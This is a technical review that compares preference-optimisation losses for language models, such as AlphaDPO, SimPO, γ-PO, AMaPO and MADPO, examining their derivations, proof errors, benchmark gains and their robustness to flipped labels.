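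M* measures each pair relative to the others, so the average target stays at γ throughout training. The rescaling is less helpful at the start, when the policy equals the reference model, because every M is zero and M* is undefined. Just after that, tiny differences between pairs produce the same spread of targets as large differences do later, so the first margins may be mostly noise.

A large M also doesn't always mean a strong preference. The policy may have separated two answers quickly because they differ in some obvious way, such as style. ODPO's scores add outside information about the gap in quality, whereas AlphaDPO uses only what the model has learned from the same labels.

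The preprint *α-DPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and the published paper's appendix give several further arguments for the method. One is that the extra term protects against flipped labels, because it gives more weight to pairs where the model's reward estimate is accurate. The term can reduce a flipped pair's influence, but only slightly. For example, if a flipped pair has u = −2 and its M is two standard deviations below average, its target drops from 0.6 to 0.2, which lowers its gradient factor from 0.93 to 0.90. Wu and colleagues did not test AlphaDPO with flipped labels.

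### A uniform reference gives no margin

Wu and colleagues claim that SimPO is DPO with a uniform distribution as its reference model, and that SimPO's margin γ is what remains of the reference term. Their proof defines the uniform distribution as one that gives each token the probability 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. A whole answer then has probability (1/V)^|y|, and

γ = β · (|y_l| − |y_w|) · log V.

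If the two answers are equally long, γ is zero. Otherwise, γ varies from pair to pair and is negative whenever the chosen answer is longer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and β = 0.1, a chosen answer that is 10 tokens longer gives a γ of −11.5. Dividing by length, as SimPO does, makes both reference terms equal to −β · log V, so they cancel and γ is zero for every pair.

Wu and colleagues reply that γ is still a constant, because the chosen and rejected answers come from "distinct subsets of the vocabulary" with fixed probabilities. But a vocabulary consists of tokens, and good and bad answers are written with the same ones. If "vocabulary" means the set of possible answers, the reply still fails, because a distribution that favours chosen answers over rejected ones isn't uniform, and only someone who knew the labels could build it.

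*RainbowPO* offers a more consistent interpretation, in which γ comes from a hypothetical reference model that ranks every training pair correctly, always by the same amount per token. This fits SimPO's loss but doesn't explain why such a reference model would be a good choice.

Other derivations of a loss without a reference model produce no margin at all. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, both start from an objective with a reward and an entropy bonus. This is the RLHF objective without its cross-entropy term. Following DPO's steps then leads to

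−log σ( β · log π_θ(y_w|x) − β · log π_θ(y_l|x) ).

Çağatan and Akgün describe SimPO's margin and length normalisation as practical additions that don't follow from the theory. They suspect that the margin partly makes up for the missing reference model. In their own experiments, an entropy bonus alone did not make up for it. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with the bonus in place of the KL penalty, no version beat the fine-tuned model they started from, whereas training with the KL penalty was stable and effective.

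Some evidence from DPO itself fits this view. *RainbowPO* added a constant margin to DPO, which already has a reference model, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 went from 41.9% to 41.7%. In a version of DPO that divides by length, adding the margin took the win rate from 44.3% to 42.8%. But Chittepu and colleagues found a small benefit from a constant margin in DPO, so the matter isn't settled.

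### AlphaDPO does not become DPO at α = 1

Wu and colleagues also present α as a dial between two known methods, with SimPO at 0 and DPO at 1. The algebra doesn't support the second half of this. Write L for the policy's log-ratio, log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x)], and Δ_ref for the reference model's. Without the rescaling of M and the division by length, the quantity inside σ is

βL − γ − αβ(L − Δ_ref) = (1 − α)βL + αβΔ_ref − γ.

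At α = 1, L cancels and leaves βΔ_ref − γ, whereas DPO has βL − βΔ_ref. The value of the loss therefore no longer depends on the policy. Training would still change the model, because the stop-gradient doesn't block the gradient through the first βL. But the gradient factor for each pair would stay at σ(γ − βΔ_ref), so the updates would not fade as the pair becomes well separated, as they do in DPO.

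Δ_ref also has the opposite sign in AlphaDPO from the one in DPO. If the reference model prefers the rejected answer, DPO requires a smaller log-ratio from the policy itself, whereas AlphaDPO requires a larger one. HyPO, from Yuan and colleagues, lies between the two because it sets Δ_ref to zero on such pairs. Unlike AlphaDPO's implicit reference model, π_ref^α becomes DPO's at α = 1. Wu and colleagues tested U · π_ref^α as an alternative, with a small α, and it did worse than AlphaDPO.

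The 2024 version also includes a proof that AlphaDPO's loss is, up to a small error, a lower bound on the loss of an online version of SimPO, which would train on the policy's own fresh answers. Wu and colleagues take this as a guarantee that minimising AlphaDPO's loss improves the policy, but the online loss can stay high while its lower bound falls, so a guarantee would need an upper bound. The bound also isn't on the true online loss, because the proof inverts the rejected answer's factor in the weighting used to imitate fresh answers.

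### The link to token-level DPO

Wu and colleagues connect M to an earlier method, TDPO. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that a DPO policy drifts away from the reference model faster on rejected answers than on chosen ones. They measure the drift with a sequential KL divergence, which compares the two models' full next-token distributions at each position in an answer and adds up the results:

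D(y) = Σ_t KL( π_ref(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(·|x, y_<t) ).

Here y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. Applying the Bradley–Terry model to rewards for single tokens gives DPO's loss with a target margin of

δ = β · D(y_l) − β · D(y_w).

Minimising this loss lowers D(y_l), which keeps the policy closer to the reference model on rejected answers. It also raises D(y_w), which Zeng and colleagues did not want. Their second version, TDPO2, therefore puts a stop-gradient on D(y_w) alone and multiplies the margin by a constant, usually 0.5. On Anthropic-HH, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, TDPO2 reached 67.3% accuracy and an entropy of 4.9, compared with 59.4% and 3.2 for DPO.

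Wu and colleagues replace the comparison of full distributions at each position with the log-ratio for the answer's token at that position. This turns D(y) into log[π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x)] and δ into M. (The published proof contains two sign errors, which cancel.) The log-ratio takes less computation, and Wu and colleagues argue that it is also less sensitive to a reference model that is unreliable at the token level.

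The approximation is rough. Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible next tokens a probability of 50%, and the policy gives them 80% and 20%. The KL divergence at that position is 0.22. The one-token version is −0.47 if the answer contains the first token and 0.92 if it contains the second. These values average 0.22 when the reference model generates the tokens. But preference training raises the probability of the tokens in chosen answers relative to those in rejected ones, so the errors tend to make M larger than δ.

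AlphaDPO also loses TDPO's control over drift. That control works through the gradient of D(y_l), but AlphaDPO puts a stop-gradient on the entire margin, so M can change the size of a pair's update but not its direction. The link to TDPO therefore gives little support to the abstract's claim that AlphaDPO "implicitly controls sequential KL divergence". Wu and colleagues also write in the abstract that this control applies between successive policy updates, but M compares the policy with the original reference model.

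In a direct test on Llama-3-8B, TDPO scored 52.8% on AlpacaEval 2, AlphaDPO with δ in place of M scored 56.9%, and ordinary AlphaDPO scored 58.7%. Most of AlphaDPO's lead over TDPO therefore came from the division by length, the base margin and the rescaling, which Wu and colleagues also credit.

### Results in four settings

Wu and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on the same preference data as SimPO. The v0.2 setting uses a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to rank the answers Llama-3-8B generated. The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and plain win rates for Arena-Hard, in percent.

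| Setting | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 31.2 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 13.4 | 20.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3-8B v0.2 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 35.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 58.8 | 57.8 | 60.8 |

AlphaDPO beat SimPO on both benchmarks in every setting. On AlpacaEval 2 the gains were 2.8, 2.1, 3.1 and 1.0 points. These average 2.25, although the paper reports an average gain of 3 points over the best baseline. AlphaDPO leads DPO by 7 points on average, but SimPO's own lead over DPO is about two thirds of that. The abstract's figures of 58.7% and 35.7% come from the v0.2 setting.

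*RainbowPO* reports standard errors of about 0.8 points for length-controlled win rates with Llama-3-8B. If AlphaDPO's win rates have similar standard errors, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Three of the four gains would then be about two standard errors or more, and Gemma's would be within one. These errors cover only the choice of test prompts. Retraining the same model with another random seed would add variation, and Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

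The adaptive part of the margin also helps when an answer's log-probability isn't divided by its length. Wu and colleagues removed this division from both SimPO and AlphaDPO, and AlphaDPO still beat SimPO by 1.5 to 2.0 points in all four settings. But in the v0.2 setting, AlphaDPO tied with DPO at 51.1%.

All four models had already gone through instruction training. *AMaPO* (2025), which introduces a later margin method, also reports results for a model built on the base version of Llama-3-8B. On that model, AlphaDPO scored 21.7% and DPO scored 18.2%.

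### What each part contributes

Wu and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time and tried other implicit reference models. The scores are again length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2 and plain for Arena-Hard.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2: Llama v0.2 | Mistral | Arena-Hard: Llama v0.2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDPO | 58.7 | 32.3 | 35.7 | 21.5 |
| No rescaling of M | 56.5 | 32.1 | 27.7 | 19.6 |
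| No stop-gradient | 2.7 | 27.2 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| γ = 0 | 51.2 | 31.9 | 33.3 | 19.3 |
| Reference U · π_θ^α | 57.2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Reference U · π_ref^α | 56.3 | 28.6 | 33.5 | 20.3 |
| Reference U · (1/π_ref)^α | 56.3 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| SimPO (reference U) | 55.6 | 30.2 | 33.6 | 20.1 |

The row for γ = 0 shows results for the method that a truly uniform reference would give. On Llama, this method scored 7.5 points below AlphaDPO and 4.4 below SimPO, so the constant margin, which the theory doesn't explain, mattered more than the adaptive one. On Mistral, the adaptive margin mattered more. Removing it lowered the score by 2.1 points, compared with 0.4 for removing γ.

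The results with alternative reference models are a reason not to read too much into small differences. U · π_ref^α and U · (1/π_ref)^α shift each pair's margin in opposite directions, yet on Llama both scored 56.3%, slightly above SimPO. On Mistral, the version with 1/π_ref came within 0.1 points of AlphaDPO without using the policy's probabilities in the margin.

Removing the stop-gradient from the Llama run reduced its score to 2.7%, far below the 24.0% that the model scored before preference training. Wu and colleagues explain only that the implicit reference model is meant to stay fixed during each update. Judging from the loss, a more specific reason may be that the policy's probabilities appear in both u and the target, so without a stop-gradient the model can lower the loss by lowering its own target.

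The rescaling can make it easier to reduce the loss by lowering the target than by raising u. With the v0.2 settings, β = 10 and α = 0.2, and answers of 400 tokens, raising the chosen answer's log-probability by 1 raises u by 10/400 = 0.025 and M by 10. If M has a standard deviation of 20, M* rises by 0.5 and the target by 0.1, four times as much as u. The loss then falls when the chosen answer becomes less likely, so training pushes its probability down. The effect is strongest at the start, when the standard deviation of M is close to zero, and stops only when the standard deviation passes 80.

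This calculation treats the mean and standard deviation of M as constants. It also doesn't explain why removing the stop-gradient lowered Mistral's score by only 5 points, even though Mistral's settings (β = 2.5 and α = 0.05) reverse the gradient over the same range of shifts in log-odds.

### KL divergence and the choice of α

Neither SimPO nor AlphaDPO has a KL penalty, so a model trained with either could drift far from its starting point. Wu and colleagues tracked the KL divergence on chosen and rejected answers during training and found that raising α left it about the same as SimPO's or slightly lower. Across the four checkpoints they tested, AlphaDPO's win rate fell only modestly as the divergence grew. Raising γ in SimPO lowers the probability of the chosen answers, as Meng and colleagues had also found, while changing α hardly affected it. A developer can therefore vary the margin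 from pair to pair without the drop in probability that comes from raising it for all of them.

The best α depends on the benchmark. In the experiment that varied α, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising as α increased, while the style-controlled Arena-Hard score rose and then fell. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need to tune α by hand. They suggest a default of 0.05, which they used for Mistral and Gemma, but they used 0.2 for both Llama settings.

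Tuning also makes the comparison with SimPO harder to judge. The paper lists search ranges that give each method 24 combinations of settings, not counting learning rates. AlphaDPO's actual search was probably wider, because the γ values it used (0.15, 0.4 and 0.6) are not among those listed (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5). SimPO's listed β values stop at 8, while AlphaDPO's results for Gemma and Llama v0.2 used a β of 10.

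## γ-PO, AMaPO and MADPO: whether clear or difficult pairs should count for more

AlphaDPO sets higher targets for pairs that training has already separated. Three other methods from 2025 also adjust each pair's influence, but not all in the same direction. γ-PO adjusts targets in the same direction as AlphaDPO, on the view that close pairs are often mislabelled. AMaPO raises the targets of pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only just ranks correctly. MADPO changes the pair weights instead of the margins, using a separately trained reward model to decide which pairs are close.

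A pair can be difficult because it is close, with a reward margin near zero, or because the model misranks it, with a clearly negative margin. The methods differ most in how they treat misranked pairs.

### γ-PO: moving the margin to clear pairs

Sun, Wu and colleagues observe in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) that most of a SimPO model's reward margins on UltraFeedback are close to zero. They take a small margin as a sign that the label is unreliable. γ-PO therefore replaces SimPO's single target margin γ with a separate target m_i for each pair. The loss becomes −log σ(ρ_i − m_i), where ρ_i is the pair's reward margin as defined by the underlying method, which can be SimPO or DPO.

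γ-PO shares out a fixed total. If there are n pairs and pair i has a share p_i of the total, its target is m_i = γ · n · p_i, so the targets always average γ. The algorithm chooses the shares that minimise

average of −log σ(ρ_i − m_i) + τ · KL(p‖uniform).

Raising a pair's target always raises its loss, most of all when ρ_i is small. Minimising the loss therefore moves margin from close and misranked pairs to clear ones. The KL term regularises the shares towards equality with strength τ. The paper's main formula gives this term the wrong sign, but the gradients in its appendix are correct.

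At each training step, the algorithm combines the current batch's reward margins with recent ones from a queue, because a single batch is a small sample. It then runs 20 rounds of updates to find the shares. This added less than 1% to training time.

At the minimum, the quantity

γ · σ(m_i − ρ_i) + τ · log(m_i/γ)

is the same for every pair. Suppose one pair is clearer than another. If its target were no higher, the quantity would be smaller for it, which breaks the equality. Its target must therefore be higher, and its gradient factor σ(m_i − ρ_i) must be lower to compensate. So γ-PO weakens DPO's emphasis on close pairs but never reverses it, whatever the value of τ.

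The same condition limits how much the targets can vary. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, the highest target is at most e^(γ/τ) times the lowest. For Llama-3-8B, Sun and colleagues list γ = 0.4 and τ = 10, which makes this factor 1.04. If γ is actually 0.4, γ-PO is almost identical to SimPO. But the listed value may be the ratio γ/β, a common way to specify SimPO's margin. With β = 10, γ would then be 4 and the factor about 1.5. On Gemma-2-9B, scores rose as τ increased to 20 and then fell, so keeping the targets fairly similar helped.

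### The link to label smoothing

Label smoothing treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε. Sun and colleagues argue that γ-PO does this implicitly, with a larger ε for less certain pairs. Their theorem gives the ε at which a smoothed loss has the same value as γ-PO's loss.

For close pairs that the model ranks correctly, the theorem gives the opposite of the paper's claim. If γ = 1 and a pair with ρ = 0.5 has a target of 0.88, the formula gives an ε of about −0.10, which cannot be a probability of error. This happens because the theorem matches the values of the two losses, while training follows their gradients. Matching the gradients gives an ε of about 0.02 for this pair, and about −0.03 for a clear pair with ρ = 3.5 and a target of 1.43. So, as intended, γ-PO trains as if the labels of close pairs were slightly less certain than under SimPO and those of clear pairs slightly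 more certain.

### AMaPO: raising the targets of pairs below the average

*AMaPO* starts from the complaint that DPO and SimPO waste effort on pairs the model already ranks correctly and don't push hard enough on those it ranks wrongly. The method uses SimPO's length-normalised reward difference, u, and computes its mean μ and standard deviation s in each batch. Pairs above the mean get a target of zero. For pairs below it, the target is

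m = β · exp( μ(μ − u)/s ),

with a stop-gradient. The loss is −log σ(u − m).

The exponential is greater than 1 when μ is positive, so the target jumps from zero to more than β as soon as a pair falls below the mean. This is a big jump, since β was 2 or 3 in the experiments. It also affects many correctly ranked pairs, because the cut-off is the batch mean and not zero. The mean rises as the model improves, and some pairs are always below it, so their updates don't fade as they would under DPO.

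The formula also depends on μ being positive. If the average pair is misranked, which could happen early in training, the exponent changes sign and reverses the intended effect, so pairs above the mean get a target and pairs below it get none.

### MADPO: weights from a reward model

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, first trains an ordinary reward model on the preference pairs. Its score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one is h, which stays fixed while the policy trains. The loss is −w · log σ(ρ), with

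w = σ(c · h)/σ(h) if h > −t, and w = 1 otherwise.

The threshold t separates close pairs from clear ones. The coefficient c depends on the size of h:

c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + [(c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min)] · exp(λ(|h| − t))).

The coefficient c is close to c_max for close pairs, equals 1 at the threshold and approaches c_min for very clear pairs. λ sets how sharply it changes. The policy is meant to settle at a reward margin of c · h instead of h, which exaggerates weak preferences and tones down strong ones.

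For example, suppose c_max = 4 and t = 3, which are among the values Rho tested, with c_min = 0 and λ = 1 for illustration. If h = 0.5, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 62% of labels would favour the better answer. MADPO gives those labels a weight of 1.34 and the opposite labels, for which h = −0.5, a weight of 0.44. This raises the weighted share of labels favouring the better answer to 83%, and the policy's margin settles at 1.6 instead of 0.5.

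MADPO strengthens the labels that the reward model agrees with and weakens those that the reward model mildly contradicts. The average weight across both kinds of label is exactly 1, so close pairs don't get more weight overall, although MADPO's description suggests that they do. Weakening the contradicted labels makes MADPO partly a method for dealing with wrong labels, but it would also suppress a real minority preference.

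The reduction for clear pairs is much weaker than intended. Setting the weight to 1 when h is below −t stops it from growing without limit when the reward model strongly contradicts a label, but it also leaves the opposite label of a clear pair with its full influence. As a result, the policy's margin on a clear pair settles no more than about 0.7 below h. For h = 5 in the example, it settles at about 4.7, while c · h is only 0.9. Rho states that the policy reaches c · h on every pair, but the proof applies only to pairs below the threshold.

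### Three pairs under each method

The table shows the size of each pair's update, w · σ(m − ρ), for a batch with equal numbers of clear pairs (ρ = 3.5), close pairs (ρ = 0.5) and misranked pairs (ρ = −1). It treats ρ as each method's own reward margin. For γ-PO, γ and τ are both 1, which makes the regulariser much weaker than in the experiments so that γ-PO's effect is visible. AMaPO uses β = 2. MADPO uses the settings from the example above, with a reward model that gives each pair the same margin as the policy does.

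| Method | Clear pair | Close pair | Misranked pair | Close ÷ clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.378 | 0.731 | 13 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 0.076 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 8 |
| γ-PO | 0.112 | 0.594 | 0.844 | 5 |
| AMaPO | 0.029 | 0.892 | 0.999 | 30 |
| MADPO | 0.028 | 0.505 | 0.149 | 18 |

Even with a weak regulariser, γ-PO gives the close pair an update about five times as large as the clear pair's. The close pair's update is also larger than under DPO, because γ-PO's targets average 1 instead of 0. γ-PO therefore protects against doubtful labels only relative to a method with a fixed margin.

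AMaPO and MADPO both put more emphasis on the close pair but treat the misranked pair in opposite ways. AMaPO gives it almost the largest update the loss allows. MADPO cuts its update to a fifth of DPO's, because here the reward model also scores the rejected response higher. If the reward model instead scored the chosen response higher by a margin of 1, the update would be 0.945. The reward model thus gives MADPO evidence about whether a misranked pair is mislabelled or just hard, which the policy's own margin can't provide.

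However, Rho trains the reward model on the same pairs that it later scores, so it may have learned some of the wrong labels. Rho proves that the loss changes only slightly when the reward model's parameters are close to those of an ideal reward model, but the proof doesn't rule out large errors caused by wrong labels.

### γ-PO's gains

Sun and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on pairs made from UltraFeedback prompts. Each model wrote five answers per prompt, and the answers that the reward model ArmoRM scored highest and lowest formed the pair. This selection removes many close pairs, so the data may contain fewer of the doubtful labels that γ-PO was designed for. The table compares SimPO with γ-SimPO, the version of γ-PO built on SimPO. Scores are length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and plain win rates for Arena-Hard, in percent.

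| Model | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | γ-SimPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO | γ-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3 | 55.4 | 31.5 | 37.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3 | 31.2 | 20.7 | 22.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.9 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.3 | 39.0 | 59.0 | 64.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 4.4% is a relative improvement, equivalent to an average of 1.5 percentage points. It averages the gains over the best competing method on each of three measures for each model, the third being AlpacaEval 2's plain win rate.

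Standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 are about 1.4 points per model, so only Qwen's gain over SimPO is clearly larger than chance. On Arena-Hard, the 95% confidence intervals for SimPO and γ-SimPO don't overlap for Llama, Gemma or Qwen. But SimPO did worse than plain DPO on this benchmark for Llama and Gemma, so it was a weak baseline for those two models. Gains of about 6 points are also surprisingly large for targets that may differ by only a few percent, and tuning or variation between training runs could explain some of them.

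γ-DPO beat DPO on every measure in all four models. The largest gain was on Arena-Hard with Qwen, from 54.3% to 68.4%. However, γ-DPO adds a positive average margin as well as varying it, and Sun and colleagues did not compare it with DPO plus a fixed margin.

They also tested robustness directly by flipping labels at random in Mistral's training data. The scores below average the three measures.

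| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| SimPO with label smoothing | 27.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 |
| γ-SimPO | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 |

γ-SimPO had the highest score at each flip rate, but it also lost the most. Its score fell by 4.3 points at 20%, compared with 3.8 for SimPO and 3.0 for SimPO with label smoothing. Its lead therefore came from doing better on the original data, not from coping better with flipped labels.

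### Better ranking with AMaPO

*AMaPO* reports results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can tell a good answer from a subtly worse one. The better answer has the better style in the easy cases and the worse style in the hard cases. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Base" means the researchers fine-tuned the base model themselves before preference training.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | AMaPO |
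|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 55.8 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 54.6 | 56.9 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 53.2 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 53.4 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 56.5 |

AMaPO beat DPO by 2.3 to 4.0 points and SimPO by 0.6 to 1.7. AlphaDPO, which moves its targets in roughly the opposite direction, was within half a point of AMaPO in three of the four settings. The RM-Bench results have no error bars, so these small differences don't show which direction is better. On the hard cases, every method did far worse than guessing (AMaPO scored between 16% and 25%), which suggests that all of the models still rely heavily on style.

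AMaPO also improved the generated answers. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled win rate was 1.4 to 4.4 points above SimPO's, with reported standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.6 points. The largest gain was on Llama-3-8B Base, where its answers were also about 11% shorter than SimPO's.

In AMaPO's ablations, removing any part of the margin formula lowered the base model's win rate. But on Llama-3-8B Instruct, removing the rule that sets the target to zero above the mean raised the win rate from 46.1% to 48.6%. Removing the exponential, or both the exponential and the normalisation, also raised it by about 1 point. The zero-target rule is the clearest difference between AMaPO and SimPO, and it may help one model while hurting another.

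Increasing the batch size from 16 to 64 pairs, which gives a better estimate of the mean margin, raised ranking accuracy on RM-Bench's hard cases from 24.5% to 25.8% but lowered the win rate for written responses on AlpacaEval 2 from 27.9% to 22.1%. AMaPO also scored below SimPO on MATH in all four settings. The paper suggests that mathematics may benefit from a positive margin on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which is closer to γ-PO's approach.

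### MADPO on summaries

Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 human-labelled pairs of Reddit post summaries and tested it on 1,000 held-out posts. Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of summaries twice, once in each order, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The net win rate is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

Across five sampling temperatures, MADPO's net win rate was 31 to 35 points against DPO and 65 to 68 against IPO, which uses a squared-error loss to give every pair the same target margin. Against β-DPO, which adjusts β during training, it was 2.2 to 11.3 points. Rho gives no error bars, but with 1,000 comparisons the standard error is at most about 3 points, so the lead over DPO is clear but the smallest lead over β-DPO could be chance.

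Rho also compared partial versions of MADPO with the original Qwen model. Plain DPO had a net win rate of 42 to 45 points. Changing the weights only for clear pairs gave 48 to 52, and changing them only for close pairs gave 80 to 83. Changing the weights of clear pairs had a small effect, as expected from the formula, which barely lowers them.

Rho concludes that learning harder from subtle preferences matters most. But the version that changes only close pairs also cuts the weight of labels that the reward model mildly contradicts. The gain could come largely from giving wrong labels less weight, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. A run that only lowered the weight of contradicted labels would help to tell them apart.

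The results also depend heavily on the settings. With β fixed at 0.1 and greedy decoding, raising c_max from 2 to 6 increased the net win rate over the original model from 39 to 59 points. A c_max of 2 did no better than the tuned DPO model, and a c_max of 6 was still 21 points below the 80 reached in the ablation.

In a stress test, Rho reversed the labels of 30% of the training pairs, choosing only pairs with large reward-model margins. MADPO's gradients stayed about as small as DPO's, whereas a version without the special case for contradicted labels had gradients orders of magnitude larger. This confirms that training is stable, but it doesn't show that MADPO resists wrong labels, because MADPO gives the reversed labels a weight of 1, the same as DPO, even though the reward model contradicts them most strongly.

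All of these results come from one model family and one task, and Rho makes no claim that MADPO is better in general.

### Changing β instead

Some methods adjust β instead of the margin or the weight. β-DPO, a 2024 method from several of the researchers behind AlphaDPO, sets a new β for each batch. In Rho's notation, it is

β_batch = β · (1 + a · (average log-ratio margin − h_0)),

where a is a scaling factor, h_0 is a threshold, and the log-ratio margin is ρ without the factor β. Batches of clear pairs get a larger β and batches of close pairs a smaller one. The policy can therefore move further on close pairs, which puts β-DPO nearer to MADPO than to γ-PO.

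Rho points out that β in β-DPO can become negative on a batch with many misranked pairs. With a = 0.5 and h_0 = 0, an average margin of −3 would make β −0.5 times its usual value, and training would then push the model towards the rejected answers. A single β per batch also can't suit both the clear and the close pairs in it. β-DPO also samples pairs with margins near h_0 more often, so many batches leave out pairs with very high or very low margins.

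ε-DPO, from 2025, chooses β for each pair by checking how the model's preference would change if β were slightly higher or lower. DualLoop-DPO, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, raises β on uncertain batches. If the uncertain batches are mostly those with close pairs, this is the opposite of β-DPO's rule. Because a larger β also enlarges the first updates, it protects against wrong labels mainly later in training.

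### When difficult pairs do harm

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model should train on its most difficult pairs at all. They first recorded the training step after which a model reliably ranked each held-out pair correctly. The pairs reached this point in a similar order across random seeds, training subsets and models, so some pairs do seem harder than others.

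Tracking every pair this way takes a lot of compute, so they used a measure that needs less. They split the dataset in half, trained a DPO model on each half and measured its loss on the other. They did this for three splits and used each pair's average held-out loss as its difficulty. This measure had correlations of about 0.93 with the order of learning. A pair with a margin of zero has a loss of 0.69, so a much higher loss means that the models not trained on the pair misranked it by a clear margin.

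Gao and colleagues then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner dataset. Performance rose while the models trained on easier pairs and fell when the hardest ones were added. Training on only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, or 60% of the smaller dataset, worked better than training on all the pairs. The order of the easy pairs made little difference. With Qwen-2.5 models on the smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity.

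Wrong labels could also explain why difficult pairs do harm. The paper tested this by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still fell. But this only rules out that most of those labels were wrong, because if 30% were wrong, flipping every label would leave 70% wrong. Two of the three hardest pairs printed in the paper are mislabelled by its own account, and the harm was greater on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain labelling errors. Mislabelled pairs probably contribute to the harm, although they wouldn't by themselves explain why larger models can use more of the data.

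These results count most directly against AMaPO, which gives the most weight to misranked pairs. They only partly support γ-PO, because removing the hardest pairs is a much stronger intervention than slightly lowering their targets, as γ-PO does. They are less relevant to MADPO, because Gao and colleagues found that reward-model margins overlapped heavily between easy and difficult pairs, so the pairs MADPO treats as close are often not the ones that are difficult for a policy.

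Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback with the ordinary DPO loss. It can be compared with AMaPO, because both papers report the same scores for the fine-tuned starting models, DPO and SimPO. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Method | Llama-3-8B Base | Mistral-7B Base |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.1 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 21.5 |
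| AMaPO | 26.4 | 24.3 |
| Selective DPO | 24.9 | 27.1 |

AMaPO and Selective DPO both beat DPO by a wide margin, although AMaPO concentrates on the pairs that Selective DPO removes. AMaPO is built on SimPO, which accounts for about half of its gain on Llama and about two thirds on Mistral. None of Selective DPO's gain comes from SimPO, but Gao and colleagues chose its 50% cut-off using the same AlpacaEval prompts, scored by a reward model, so its result may be somewhat inflated. Models trained with Selective DPO also tend to write longer answers.

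Leaving out hard pairs can weaken some of a model's skills. On GSM8K, the Mistral model scored 14.5% after Selective DPO and 30.4% after DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the loss of mathematical examples, many of which are among the difficult pairs. Training on the easiest 60% of pairs instead of the easiest 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

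## Uncertainty-penalized DPO and TUR-DPO: weaker updates on uncertain pairs

Unlike Selective DPO, uncertainty-penalized DPO (2024) and TUR-DPO (2026) keep every pair and are designed to weaken the updates on the uncertain ones. Uncertainty-penalized DPO measures uncertainty with several reward models, and TUR-DPO measures it by checking each answer's reasoning. Both papers report gains over DPO, but weaker updates on uncertain pairs seem to explain little of either gain.

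### Pessimism about rewards

Uncertainty-penalized DPO takes its penalty from offline reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a fixed dataset and can't try new actions. No dataset covers every action, so some estimated rewards are too high, and a policy that maximises the estimates tends to favour the overestimated actions. The standard remedy, called pessimism, subtracts the uncertainty of each estimate from the estimate. The result is a lower confidence bound, a value that the true reward probably exceeds.

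*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which one of two answers has a slightly higher estimated reward but a much larger uncertainty. DPO favours that answer, although the other is the more sensible choice. Suppose the estimated rewards are 2.1 and 2.0, the uncertainties are 1 and 0.2, and the reference model assigns both answers the same probability. With β = 0.1, DPO's ideal policy favours the first answer by about 2.7 to 1. Subtracting the uncertainties leaves rewards of 1.1 and 1.8, and the ideal policy then favours the second answer by about 1,100 to 1.

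*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that pessimism works when the reward is a linear function of known features. A trained policy can fall short of a better one because the estimated reward is wrong on either policy's answers. Errors on the trained policy's own answers are hard to bound, because training favours answers with high estimates. If the penalised reward is never above the true one, these errors can't make the policy look better than it is. The shortfall is then at most twice the penalty, averaged over the better policy's answers, so the data need to cover good answers but not every possible answer.

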